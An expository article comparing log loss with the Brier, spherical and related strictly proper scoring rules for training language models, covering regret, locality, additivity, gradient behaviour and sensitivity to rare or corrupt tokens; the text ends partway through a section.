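# Log loss compared with other proper scoring rules for training language models

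## What a scoring rule is and how a language model is trained with one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers train it by scoring those probabilities against the word that actually came next, over trillions of words, and adjusting the network to improve the scores. The usual scoring formula is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Machine learning papers also call it cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood.

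Log loss is one of many strictly proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best average score only for reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score and the spherical score are also strictly proper, and either could in principle replace log loss. The rules differ in how much they penalize imperfect forecasts. Since no language model is perfect, the choice of rule might affect how models handle rare words, how confident they are and how often they make things up, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

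### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most common English words are one token each, but the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy is 27 tokens. The text so far is called the context, and the fixed list of tokens the model can choose from is called its vocabulary.

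The network computes a real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy case with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". An exponential is always positive, so softmax can make a probability tiny but never exactly zero.

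To write text, the program samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Users can adjust the probabilities before sampling by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 makes the forecast sharper without changing the network, so the four probabilities above become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each token in a very large body of text. At every position it receives the true text up to that point rather than its own earlier predictions, a practice known as teacher forcing. The general formula for cross-entropy sums over the whole vocabulary, but the target is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all the others, so the loss is minus the log of the probability the network gave to the true token. The training program averages this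 loss over a batch of text and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that lowers the average. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions.

After pretraining, instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, still using cross-entropy. Preference alignment then makes the model more likely to give responses that people (or another model) chose over alternatives, and a last stage of reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching correct answers on problems with a clear solution. In these last two stages, the aim is no longer to predict a given text. Before attributing a chatbot's behaviour to log loss, researchers therefore have to check that the base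 model behaved the same way.

### Grading a probability

The problem of grading probabilities came out of weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) noted that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. Probabilities are hard to grade because a single outcome may not show whether they were right. If a forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain, a dry day does not prove it wrong.

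Some natural ways of scoring a forecast reward dishonesty. The teaching notebook *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) uses absolute loss as its example of a rule that fails. Absolute loss is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance of rain. If she says 0.7, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 1, it is 0.30, so she does better by claiming a certainty she doesn't have. If the distance is squared, her expected loss is 0.21 when she says 0.7 and 0.30 when she says 1, and no other number does better than 0.7. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs, and he proposed squared error.

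The general definition needs a little notation. Let there be m possible outcomes. A forecast p is a list of m probabilities that add up to 1, and q is the list of true probabilities. A scoring rule S(p, i) is a formula that gives a number to the forecast p once outcome i has occurred. Higher is better here, and a loss is a score with its sign reversed. (The literature uses both conventions, which causes a good deal of confusion.) The expected score of p is the average over outcomes, weighted by the truth:

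S(p, q) = Σ qᵢ S(p, i)

The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no forecast has a higher expected score than the true distribution q. It is strictly proper if only q reaches that maximum. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, list the zero-one score, which is 1 when the outcome with the highest stated probability occurs and 0 when it doesn't. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast that ranks the most likely outcome first has the same expected score. Training a network only for top-guess accuracy would therefore not push its other probabilities toward their true values.

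I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. In 1956 John McCarthy clearly stated the condition that makes a scoring rule proper, though the word "proper" seems to date from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

### Three rules and their relatives

The logarithmic score of a forecast when outcome i occurs is log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the forecast gave that outcome. The score is 0 when pᵢ is 1 and falls without limit as pᵢ approaches 0. Log loss is this score with the sign changed. Statisticians call the rule local because the score doesn't depend on how the forecast divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes.

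The Brier score starts from the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. One minus that distance works out as

2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ²

and lies between −1 and 1. The second term is what makes the rule proper. With 2pᵢ alone, the best policy would be to put all the probability on the favourite; the sum of squares grows as a forecast becomes more concentrated, and it grows at just the rate that takes the profit out of exaggeration. Textbooks write the Brier score in several ways. Gneiting and Raftery's version, for instance, is lower by 1 throughout. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number changes neither the best forecast nor the ranking of the others.

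The spherical score, which comes from work by Roby in the 1960s, makes the same correction by division:

pᵢ / ‖p‖, where ‖p‖ = √(Σ pⱼ²)

Here ‖p‖ is the Euclidean length of the forecast, treated as a vector in m-dimensional space. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

The Brier and spherical scores each belong to a family with an adjustable exponent α greater than 1. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the two families as follows.

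Power score: α pᵢ^(α−1) − (α − 1) Σ pⱼ^α

Pseudo-spherical score: pᵢ^(α−1) / (Σ pⱼ^α)^((α−1)/α)

Setting α = 2 gives the Brier score in the first family and the spherical score in the second. If we subtract 1 from either score and divide by α − 1, the result tends to log pᵢ as α falls towards 1. Log loss is therefore the end point of two continuous ranges of bounded rules, and someone who finds it too severe can move away from it gradually by increasing α.

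### Regret

Proper scoring rules differ in how much they penalize a wrong forecast. If the true distribution is q, the regret of a forecast p is the expected score lost by forecasting p instead of q, S(q, q) − S(p, q). It is zero when p = q and, for a strictly proper rule, positive otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery call it the divergence. Deriving it for each rule takes a line or two.

For the log score, Σ qᵢ log qᵢ minus Σ qᵢ log pᵢ equals Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the forecast p from the truth q, usually called the forward KL divergence. It weights each log ratio by the true probability qᵢ, so swapping p and q generally gives a different value.

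The expected Brier score is 2 Σ pᵢqᵢ − Σ pᵢ². Completing the square gives Σ qᵢ² − Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², so the regret is the squared distance between p and q. The expected spherical score is Σ pᵢqᵢ / ‖p‖, which equals ‖q‖ times the cosine similarity of p and q, so its regret is ‖q‖ × (1 − cosine similarity).

| Rule | Score when i occurs | Range | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | log pᵢ | −∞ to 0 | Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) |
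| Brier | 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ² | −1 to 1 | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² |
| Spherical | pᵢ / ‖p‖ | 0 to 1 | ‖q‖ (1 − cosine of the angle between p and q) |

A perfect forecaster still has a positive log loss whenever the outcome is uncertain. The expected loss is the entropy of q, a fixed amount that measures how unpredictable the outcome is, plus the regret, which is the only part training can lower.

Many strictly proper rules exist besides these three, and any bounded, strictly convex function G on the set of forecasts gives one. The graph of G is a bowl above this set, and a flat sheet placed against its underside touches it at the forecast p. The score for outcome i is the sheet's height over the corner where outcome i is certain. Because the sheet is flat, the expected score under q is its height over q. The bowl lies above the sheet everywhere except at p, so the expected score is below G(q) unless p = q,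 and the regret is the gap between the sheet and the bowl at q. McCarthy and Savage found this representation for finite sets of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery proved rigorously that, apart from some irregular cases, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex function in this way. G is Σ pⱼ² for the Brier score, the length ‖p‖ for the spherical score, and Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, the negative entropy, for the log score.

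### A worked example

Suppose that only three tokens can follow some context, with true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that a model gives them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The model ranks the tokens correctly but gives the most likely one too much probability. Sampling from the true distribution at temperature 0.5 would have much the same effect. With natural logarithms, the model's expected log score is 0.7 log 0.9 + 0.2 log 0.08 + 0.1 log 0.02 = −0.970, whereas the true probabilities would score −0.802. The table gives the same comparison for the other two rules and adds a second faulty forecast, which gives the most likely token exactly its true probability but the rarest token almost none.

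| Forecast | Expected log score | Expected Brier score | Expected spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.802 | 0.540 | 0.735 |
| Too sharp: 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.970 | 0.479 | 0.717 |
| Rare token neglected: 0.7, 0.299, 0.001 | −1.182 | 0.520 | 0.722 |

The true distribution has the best expected score in every column because the scoring rules are proper. Values in different columns aren't comparable, since multiplying the spherical score by ten, for example, would give an equivalent rule. Within each column, the two faulty forecasts can be ranked, and the ranking depends on the rule. Under the log score, the forecast that neglects the rare token is worse, with a regret of 0.380 against 0.168 for the sharpened forecast. Under the Brier score, the sharpened forecast is worse, with a regret of 0.061 against 0.020. The spherical score gives the same ranking as the Brier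 score.

More data would not settle the matter, because these are already averages over infinitely many draws. Waghmare and Ziegel argue that, in general, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much evidence there is, and that choosing a rule means choosing which imperfection to tolerate. When a network cannot match the true distribution, the loss function helps determine which imperfect forecast it learns.

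### From one token to a whole text

A language model forecasts whole texts as well as single tokens. The probability it gives to a text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 with "all" in the context, so the probability of "all the" is about 0.34.

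One could try to grade the forecast at the level of texts, but there are far too many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are around 10⁹⁰ possible texts of twenty tokens. The log score needs the probability of only one of these, the text that occurred. The Brier score needs the sum of the squares of all of them, and the spherical score needs the square root of that sum. Shao and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the rule one token at a time. At each position the forecast is a list as long as the vocabulary, softmax has already computed every entry, and the sum of squares is easy. The loss for a text is then the sum of the losses at its positions:

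loss = −Σₜ S(p(· | x₍<t₎), xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, x₍<t₎ is everything before it, and p(· | x₍<t₎) is the model's forecast for that position.

A model that matches the true next-token distribution in every context also matches the true distribution over whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. A strictly proper scoring rule favours this match. In any given context, the next tokens occur with their true conditional probabilities, so the model's average loss there is the expected loss of its forecast under those probabilities. With a strictly proper rule, that expected loss is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The total loss sums these expected losses over all contexts, each weighted by how often the context occurs. Because of teacher forcing, the weights depend on the text and not on the model,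 so the model can't reduce its total loss by making easy contexts more frequent. If the model can match every conditional distribution at once, doing so therefore gives the lowest possible loss. Waghmare and Ziegel state the underlying theorem for any kind of forecast that depends on given information: matching the conditional distributions minimises the expected loss for all such problems exactly when the scoring rule is proper.

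A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the token log losses add up to the log loss of the whole text. Minimising that sum amounts to maximum likelihood, the standard method of classical statistics. Summing Brier or spherical scores over tokens gives a different total from scoring the whole text with the same rule, although the optimum is the same.

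The argument relies on two conditions that seldom hold in practice. The first is that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true distribution. When none does, statisticians call the model misspecified. The second is that training averages the score over infinitely many occasions. A long context typically appears in the data only once, with one continuation, and the network has to estimate the probabilities of other continuations from what it has learned in similar contexts. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules with the same ideal solution still have different biases when the data are finite.

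This limits which traits of a model can be attributed to log loss. A trait that the model would still have if it matched the true distribution exactly comes from the text, because every strictly proper rule would lead to that distribution. A trait that appears only after preference alignment or reinforcement learning also needs an explanation other than log loss. The choice of rule can affect only how a model falls short of the true distribution, including which errors it makes.

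The notebook *Proper Scoring Rules* leaves open what the best reasons are for using a rule other than log probability when the forecast is already a normalised distribution, as softmax output always is. One view is that there are no good ones, because log loss scores a text by the probability the model gave it and ties training directly to maximum likelihood. A second view is that a bounded rule such as the Brier or spherical score would do better, because the log score has no floor and a small change in a tiny probability can change it greatly. A third view is that the choice hardly matters, because all the rules share one optimum and a capable model with plenty of data ends up close to it under any of them.

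## The case for log loss

### Locality

With three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved this in 1966 for rules that change smoothly with the forecast, though statisticians often cite Bernardo (1979), *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, for the result. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, state precisely that the loss when outcome x occurs must have the form a(x) − λ log pₓ, with λ positive. The term a(x) may vary between outcomes but not with the forecast, so it never changes which forecast does better.

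The proof is short enough to sketch. Suppose a forecaster loses f(pᵢ) when outcome i occurs, and three outcomes have true probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. Her expected loss is

q₁f(p₁) + q₂f(p₂) + q₃f(p₃)

If the rule is proper, the expected loss is lowest at p = q, so moving a small amount of forecast probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2 must leave it unchanged to first order. That requires q₁f′(q₁) = q₂f′(q₂), where f′ is the slope of f. Because there is a third outcome, q₁ and q₂ can be any two positive numbers with a sum below 1. So x f′(x) has the same value at 0.6 as at 0.2, and the same value at 0.7 as at 0.2, which means its values at 0.6 and 0.7 are also equal. The same reasoning works for any two probabilities between 0 and 1, so x f′(x) is constant. Only a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant, has that property. With two outcomes the argument fails, because q₂ has to be 1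 − q₁ and the equation relates each number only to its complement. The Brier score then counts as local too, since one probability determines the whole forecast.

*In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) later showed that the smoothness condition is unnecessary if the loss always falls when the probability assigned to the actual outcome rises.

For text, locality once seemed a decisive reason to choose log loss. The other rules require the probabilities of all possible texts, which no computer can list, and Shao and colleagues give this as the main reason only the log score came into wide use for language generation.

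Applying the other scoring rules to each token removes this obstacle. Even log loss needs the full softmax at each token, because each probability depends on a sum over the whole vocabulary. A supplement to *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) allows any strictly proper rule in the token-by-token objective. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) uses a token-level Brier loss in models that generate text by gradually removing noise from vectors. After equal amounts of further training from the same starting models, the Brier version generated text with lower perplexity (a measure of how surprising the text is) than the cross-entropy version.

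Sampling can help even when nobody can compute the probabilities. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, built a model that produces a vector representing several tokens at once, without giving probabilities. To evaluate it, they draw two samples, add one point for each sample that matches the true text, and subtract one point if the samples match each other. Two independent samples match with probability Σ pⱼ², so the average result is exactly the Brier score. They applied this method to runs of one to four tokens, and on ordinary language models the combined measure had a correlation of −0.966 with cross-entropy. The method wouldn't work for a page of text, because sampled pages would almost never match each other or the true text, so nearly every estimate would be zero. They trained the model with a different strictly proper rule, the energy score,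 which compares the distances between sampled vectors and the true one.

The uniqueness theorem also depends on a strict definition of locality. Dawid and colleagues describe many proper rules that depend on the probabilities of the outcome and a few designated neighbours. Unlike the log score, some of these can be computed even when the forecaster knows her probabilities only up to a common factor.

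### Should the other probabilities count?

Some philosophers want a local rule even where it saves no computation. McCutcheon imagines an experiment in which someone tosses a coin of uncertain bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die, also of uncertain bias. Amy assigns probability 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails followed by a six, and 0.2 to tails followed by another number. Beatrice assigns 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. They agree about the coin and disagree only about the die.

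When the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier score is 0.860 and Beatrice's is 0.865, where higher is better. Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Under the log score they tie. McCutcheon thinks Amy's complaint has no good answer and counts against every scoring rule except the logarithmic one.

He also argues that measures of accuracy should agree with measures of confirmation. If one model gave the observed outcome a probability of 0.6 and another gave it 0.3, a Bayesian doubles the odds of the first model over the second, whatever probabilities they gave the other outcomes. The difference between their log scores is the logarithm of that factor. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, makes the same connection and points out that the quadratic (Brier) and spherical rules can give a worse score to the forecaster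 who gave the observed outcome more probability. If the first outcome occurs, a forecast of 0.52, 0.48 and 0 gets a worse Brier score than one of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 (0.539 against 0.625, where higher is better).

Bickel compared Brier and log scores using data from a Stanford course in which students answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. Over five years and 1,030 students, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 on individual questions and was 0.991 for total exam scores. Reversals in rank do occur, but they mostly disappear when the scores for even fifteen answers are added up.

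A defender of the Brier score can give Amy a similar answer. The sum of squares that made her score 0.005 worse also makes the rule proper, so it can't be dropped when the outcome is heads. Over many experiments, the die will sometimes be rolled, and an honest forecaster will score better on average. A training loss is an average over many tokens, so unfairness in a single case matters less than it would in marking one student's answer.

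The blog essay *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) raises a different objection, from philosophy. The local log rule is strictly proper only among forecasts that already obey the laws of probability, since a forecaster who gives every outcome a probability of 1 always has zero loss. Philosophers therefore can't use this rule to derive the laws of probability from the pursuit of accuracy. McCutcheon assumes that forecasters obey those laws, and softmax ensures that a language model's forecasts do.

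### Additivity and code length

The log losses of a text's tokens add up to the log loss of the text. With logarithms to base 2, the log loss of a forecast is the number of bits the forecaster still had to learn when the outcome arrived. McCutcheon explains this with a guessing game in which one player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024. Asking whether the number is above 512 halves the possibilities whatever the answer, which is a gain of one bit, and ten such questions find the number. Asking whether it is above 256 is riskier. The answer "no" has a 1/4 chance and gains two bits, but "yes" gains only 0.415, so the average gain is 0.811 bits.

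Training a network to lower its log loss also trains it to compress text. A compression program that gives short codes to likely texts can store a text of probability P in about −log₂ P bits, provided the program that unpacks the file has the same model. A model's total log loss on a text is therefore the size of the compressed file, give or take a bit or two.

Brier scores have no such reading, because they don't add up. Take a text of two tokens, with two candidates at each position, and suppose each model's second forecast is the same whatever the first token was. Model A gives each of the true tokens a probability of 1/2. Model B gives the first 1/3 and the second 4/5. (The numbers come from McCutcheon, whose example is rain in New York and Tokyo.)

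| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, added over tokens (bits) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.585 + 0.322 = 1.907 |
| Log loss of the whole text (bits) | 2 | 1.907 |
| Brier score, added over tokens | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.111 + 0.92 = 1.031 |
| Brier score of the whole text | 0.25 | 0.156 |

The last row uses the forecasts for all four possible texts. Model A gives each of them 1/4. Model B gives the true text 4/15 and the others 1/15, 8/15 and 2/15, so its score is 8/15 − 85/225, or 0.156. A higher Brier score is better here, so B does better when we add up the token scores, but A does better when we score the text as a whole. If a developer merged each pair of tokens into a single vocabulary entry and kept the same probabilities, the log losses would stay the same but the Brier ranking would reverse.

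Regret under log loss adds up as well, and McCutcheon uses this against the best-known argument for the Brier score. The economist Reinhard Selten held that regret should be symmetric, so that forecasting p when the truth is q gives the same regret as forecasting q when the truth is p. The Brier score has this property and log loss doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives 1/2 to an event with a true probability of 1/4, and another gives 1/4 to an unrelated event with a true probability of 1/2. Each has a Brier regret of 0.125. If each also forecasts the other's event exactly right, and they are scored on the four joint outcomes, their Brier regrets become unequal, at 0.063 and 0.078. Under log loss, a correct forecast of an unrelated event doesn't change the regret.

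The token-by-token Brier sum is still proper, and a developer may have no use for the Brier score of a whole text. But the sum depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, and it isn't a likelihood. Selten knew of the connection between the log score and maximum likelihood but still called the log score "not really recommendable", mainly because it is so sensitive to very small probabilities.

### How strongly each loss corrects a mistake

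Training adjusts a network in proportion to the slope of the loss, so the network learns almost nothing when the slope is close to zero. The slopes with respect to the logits, z₁ to zₘ, depend on how the logits affect the probabilities. Raising zₖ slightly changes each probability pⱼ at the rate pⱼ(δⱼₖ − pₖ), where δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. If y is the token that occurred, the error on token k is the forecast minus the outcome, eₖ = pₖ − δₖᵧ.

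Log loss is −log pᵧ, which equals log Σ exp(zⱼ) − zᵧ. Its slope in zₖ is

pₖ − δₖᵧ = eₖ

The Brier loss is Σ pⱼ² − 2pᵧ, and its slope in each pⱼ is 2eⱼ. Multiplying by the rates above and adding up gives

2pₖ (eₖ − Σ pⱼeⱼ)

Under log loss, the correction to a token's logit equals the error in its probability. Under the Brier loss, the correction has an extra factor of pₖ, the token's probability, so a token with a tiny probability gets a tiny correction even when it was the right answer. With two possible outcomes and a probability p on the right one, the correction has size 1 − p under log loss and 4p(1 − p)² under the Brier loss.

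| Probability on the right answer | Log loss correction | Brier loss correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.324 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0004 |

The Brier loss corrects a confidently wrong model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.01 about as much as a model that gave it 0.9. The problem is worse at the start of training, when a network with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/32,000. The slope of the loss with respect to the right token's logit then has a magnitude of nearly 1 under log loss and about 0.00006 under the Brier loss.

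Log loss is also convex in the logits, which means that its graph never curves downward in any direction. Its curvature along any line equals the variance, under the forecast, of the rates at which the logits change along that line, and a variance is never negative. The Brier loss is not convex. With two outcomes, it curves downward whenever the right answer has a probability below 1/3, and it flattens out as that probability approaches zero. The spherical score and every other bounded rule used with softmax also fail to be convex, because a convex function defined for all possible logits cannot have an upper bound unless it is constant.

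This may be the most practical argument for log loss, but it has limits. Convexity in the logits rules out false minima only if the logits depend linearly on the parameters, as when training just the last layer of a network. Training a deep network is non-convex under any of these rules. A larger step size easily fixes a uniformly small slope, and many training programs rescale their steps automatically. Rescaling doesn't change the proportions, though, so a confident mistake still gets a much smaller share of the total correction under the Brier loss than under log loss. That may be an advantage if the apparent mistake comes from a typing error in the data.

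Shao and colleagues found that their models learned more slowly from scratch with the Brier loss than with log loss. They hypothesize that the larger early gradient of log loss may be one reason, but note that their training settings came from earlier work with log loss. Developers can begin with log loss and switch to another rule once the network has left the flat region.

### Selectivity

Log loss is also the strictest of the three rules in distinguishing optimal predictors from nearly optimal ones. Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, considered programs that predict an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, and compared each program's cumulative loss with that of an ideal strategy with unlimited computing time. A program is optimal for a sequence if its cumulative loss never exceeds the ideal strategy's by more than some fixed amount. Vovk proved that a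 program optimal under log loss is also optimal under every other loss that is computable, proper and mixable. The Brier and spherical losses both meet these conditions, but a program can be optimal under either of them without being optimal under log loss.

Mixable means, roughly, that one can merge several forecasts into one at little cost. More exactly, there must be a positive number η such that, for any forecasts and any weights wᵢ that add up to 1, some single forecast has a loss of at most

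−(1/η) log Σ wᵢ exp(−η × lossᵢ)

whichever outcome occurs. For log loss, η = 1 works and the single forecast is the weighted average of the probabilities. Over a long sequence, a merged forecaster does worse than the best member of a finite group by no more than a fixed amount. Vovk needs this condition because without it the ideal strategy, which one can picture as a merger of all the predictors a computer could run, might not exist.

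One of his constructions shows why the converse fails. Suppose the outcome is "no" every time, and from the second step onward a program gives "yes" a probability of t^(−3/4) at step t. A probability p for "yes" adds p² to the total squared error and, when p is small, about p to the total log loss. The total squared error stays below 1.7 however long the sequence runs, while the total log loss exceeds 120 after a million steps and keeps growing without limit. The program is optimal under squared error even though, under log loss, it falls ever further behind a program that has learned the pattern.

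Vovk concludes that researchers should prefer log loss when they compare prediction algorithms. This conclusion does not extend easily to training language models, because the theorem covers two outcomes, infinite sequences and an ideal that no computer could carry out. No real network is optimal in this sense, and the theorem does not show which loss would produce the better network of a given size from a given amount of text. The advantage of log loss also depends on probabilities close to 0 and 1. Vovk shows that if every forecast stays between ε and 1 − ε, the same programs are optimal under all smooth losses of this kind. With ε = 0.01, the programs' excess losses under log loss and squared error differ by a factor of at most about 50, apart from a constant.

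Painsky and Wornell (2018) prove a related result that does not require infinite sequences. In *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, they show that for yes-or-no outcomes, the KL divergence, which is the regret under log loss, is an upper bound on the regret under any smooth, proper and convex loss, up to a constant factor. They extend the bounds to any finite number of outcomes. For the Brier score, the factor is 1 with natural logarithms, so the squared distance between forecast and truth is never larger than the KL divergence. A model with low log regret therefore has low Brier regret too, but the converse does not hold. A forecast that gives almost no probability to an outcome with a true probability of 0.001 can have a Brier regret of a few millionths and an arbitrarily large log regret.

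However, minimizing log loss does not necessarily minimize squared error, even though it puts a ceiling on it. In the three-token example of the previous section, log loss and the Brier score ranked the two faulty forecasts in opposite orders. If a developer cared about squared error and their network could produce only those two forecasts, training on log loss would lead to the worse one.

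## The case for bounded rules, and the case that the choice hardly matters

### Selten's axioms

Experimental economists often need to compare theories that assign probabilities to what participants will do. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, listed four properties that a score for such theories should have and proved that only the quadratic (Brier) score, up to changes of scale, has them all. The score must be strictly proper, and it must not change when outcomes are relabelled or when an outcome with zero forecast probability is added. The fourth property, which Selten called neutrality and which is the only one the log score lacks, is that regret stays the same when the forecast and the true distribution are swapped.

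Selten's argument for it was about fairness. He held that if exactly one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, a fair measure should put the wrong theory the same distance from the truth, whichever theory is wrong.

Neutrality does most of the work in the proof, as the case of two outcomes shows. Every strictly proper rule comes from a bowl-shaped function G, and the regret is the gap at q between the curve and its tangent at p, which is G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)G′(p). If swapping p and q leaves this gap unchanged, then

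G(q) − G(p) = (q − p) × (G′(p) + G′(q)) / 2

In other words, the curve's rise between any two points equals the horizontal distance between them times the average of the slopes at those points. This holds for every pair only if the slope changes at a constant rate, which makes G a parabola. With more outcomes, the same holds along every straight line through the set of forecasts, and the relabelling condition then leaves only a multiple of Σ pⱼ², plus terms that make no difference. The spherical score also fails the test, because its regret depends on the length of the true distribution but not on the length of the forecast.

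Anyone who rejects neutrality, as McCutcheon does, can also reject the conclusion. But Selten's second objection to the log score doesn't depend on neutrality and would favour any bounded rule.

### Hypersensitivity

Selten called a scoring rule hypersensitive if a forecast can be arbitrarily close to the true probabilities, in straight-line distance, and still have arbitrarily large regret. The log score is hypersensitive because moving the forecast probability of a rare outcome toward zero makes the regret grow without limit while barely changing the distance. The Brier score isn't hypersensitive, because its regret is the squared distance.

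The same pattern holds for small errors. MacKay (2025) shows in *Who has the best probabilities?* that, with two outcomes, a small error in the predicted probability raises the expected loss by about half the square of the error times a factor that can depend on the true probability. For the log score, this factor is 4 when the true probability is 0.5 and about 101 when it is 0.01. For the Brier score, it is 2 at both. For the spherical score, it falls from 2.8 to 1.0, so this score is most sensitive to errors when the two outcomes are equally likely.

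A forecast of zero probability is the extreme case. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs football forecasting tournaments. He imagines a match between Brazil and Ghana in which one entrant is certain of a draw and Brazil wins. Under the log score, that entrant could forecast every other match perfectly and still finish below everyone who never forecast a zero. On MacKay's version of the Brier scale, the entrant loses one point for the mistake, as much as someone would lose over three matches by giving each result a probability of one third.

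Selten, as quoted by McCutcheon, objected that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable. He added that theorists seldom have good reasons to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰ for a very rare event. Yet if the event happens once, the log scores of two theories that assigned these probabilities differ by 11.5. A theory that gave 0.6 to what happened would need 63 occasions to gain that much over a theory that gave 0.5.

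Defenders of the log score reply that giving zero probability to something that then happens is an unlimited error. Suppose a gambler divides all her money among the outcomes in proportion to her probabilities, and the bookmaker's odds reflect his. When outcome i occurs, her money is multiplied by the ratio of her probability for i to his, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their log scores. If she gave i zero probability, she loses all her money and can't bet again. MacKay thinks the infinite penalty is accurate in such cases. McCutcheon makes a similar point about someone who would keep taking, and losing, any number of bets against an event that had already happened.

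McCutcheon also argues that very small probabilities rarely cause trouble on average. Suppose a coin has a 10⁻⁵ chance of landing neither heads nor tails. The expected regret is about 0.0001 for a forecaster who puts that chance at 10⁻¹⁰ and about 0.001 for one who puts it at 10⁻⁵⁰, so it becomes large only for absurd forecasts.

Selten had in mind comparisons of theories on a limited set of results, where one rare event can decide the outcome. Averages are more relevant to a language model because developers train and test it on so many tokens. Softmax also never outputs an exact zero. On a million-token test, one token that the model gave a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ raises the average log loss by about 0.0001.

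How severe a penalty should be may also depend on what the forecast is for. For earthquakes, MacKay suggests a proper rule that pays the forecaster 1 minus her stated probability and, if an earthquake occurs, subtracts a penalty equal to the size of that probability's natural logarithm. A forecaster who raises her estimate from one in a million to one in ten gives up about a tenth of her usual payment, but her penalty if an earthquake occurs falls from 13.8 to 2.3.

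### Garbage in the training data

The gambler's ruin argument depends on the event having really happened. In a training corpus, the next token may be there only because of a misspelling, a formatting error or a sentence pasted into the wrong place. Penalizing a model heavily for failing to predict such a token looks like a mistake, and for language models the complaint about hypersensitivity is strongest in these cases.

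Take a position in a text where 1% of the tokens in the corpus are corrupt. Let c be the distribution of clean tokens and g the distribution of corrupt ones. The corpus then follows the mixture q = 0.99c + 0.01g. Because an expected score is an average over outcomes, the expected score of a forecast p is

S(p, q) = 0.99 S(p, c) + 0.01 S(p, g)

Even a bounded rule doesn't let the model ignore the second term, because the sum is the expected score under q, and every strictly proper rule gives its best expected score to the forecast p = q. A model trained perfectly with the Brier or spherical score would therefore reproduce the garbage at the same rate as one trained with log loss. The rules differ only in how much they penalize a model for leaving the garbage out.

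Suppose the clean text always continues with the same token, and the corrupt 1% is spread evenly over 1,000 others. A model that ignores the corrupt text might give the clean token a probability of 0.999999 and divide the remaining millionth among the rest. The table shows the regret of that forecast under each of the three rules. Because the rules use different scales, it also shows, for comparison, the regret of an ordinary mistake, giving 0.6 to one of two equally likely tokens.

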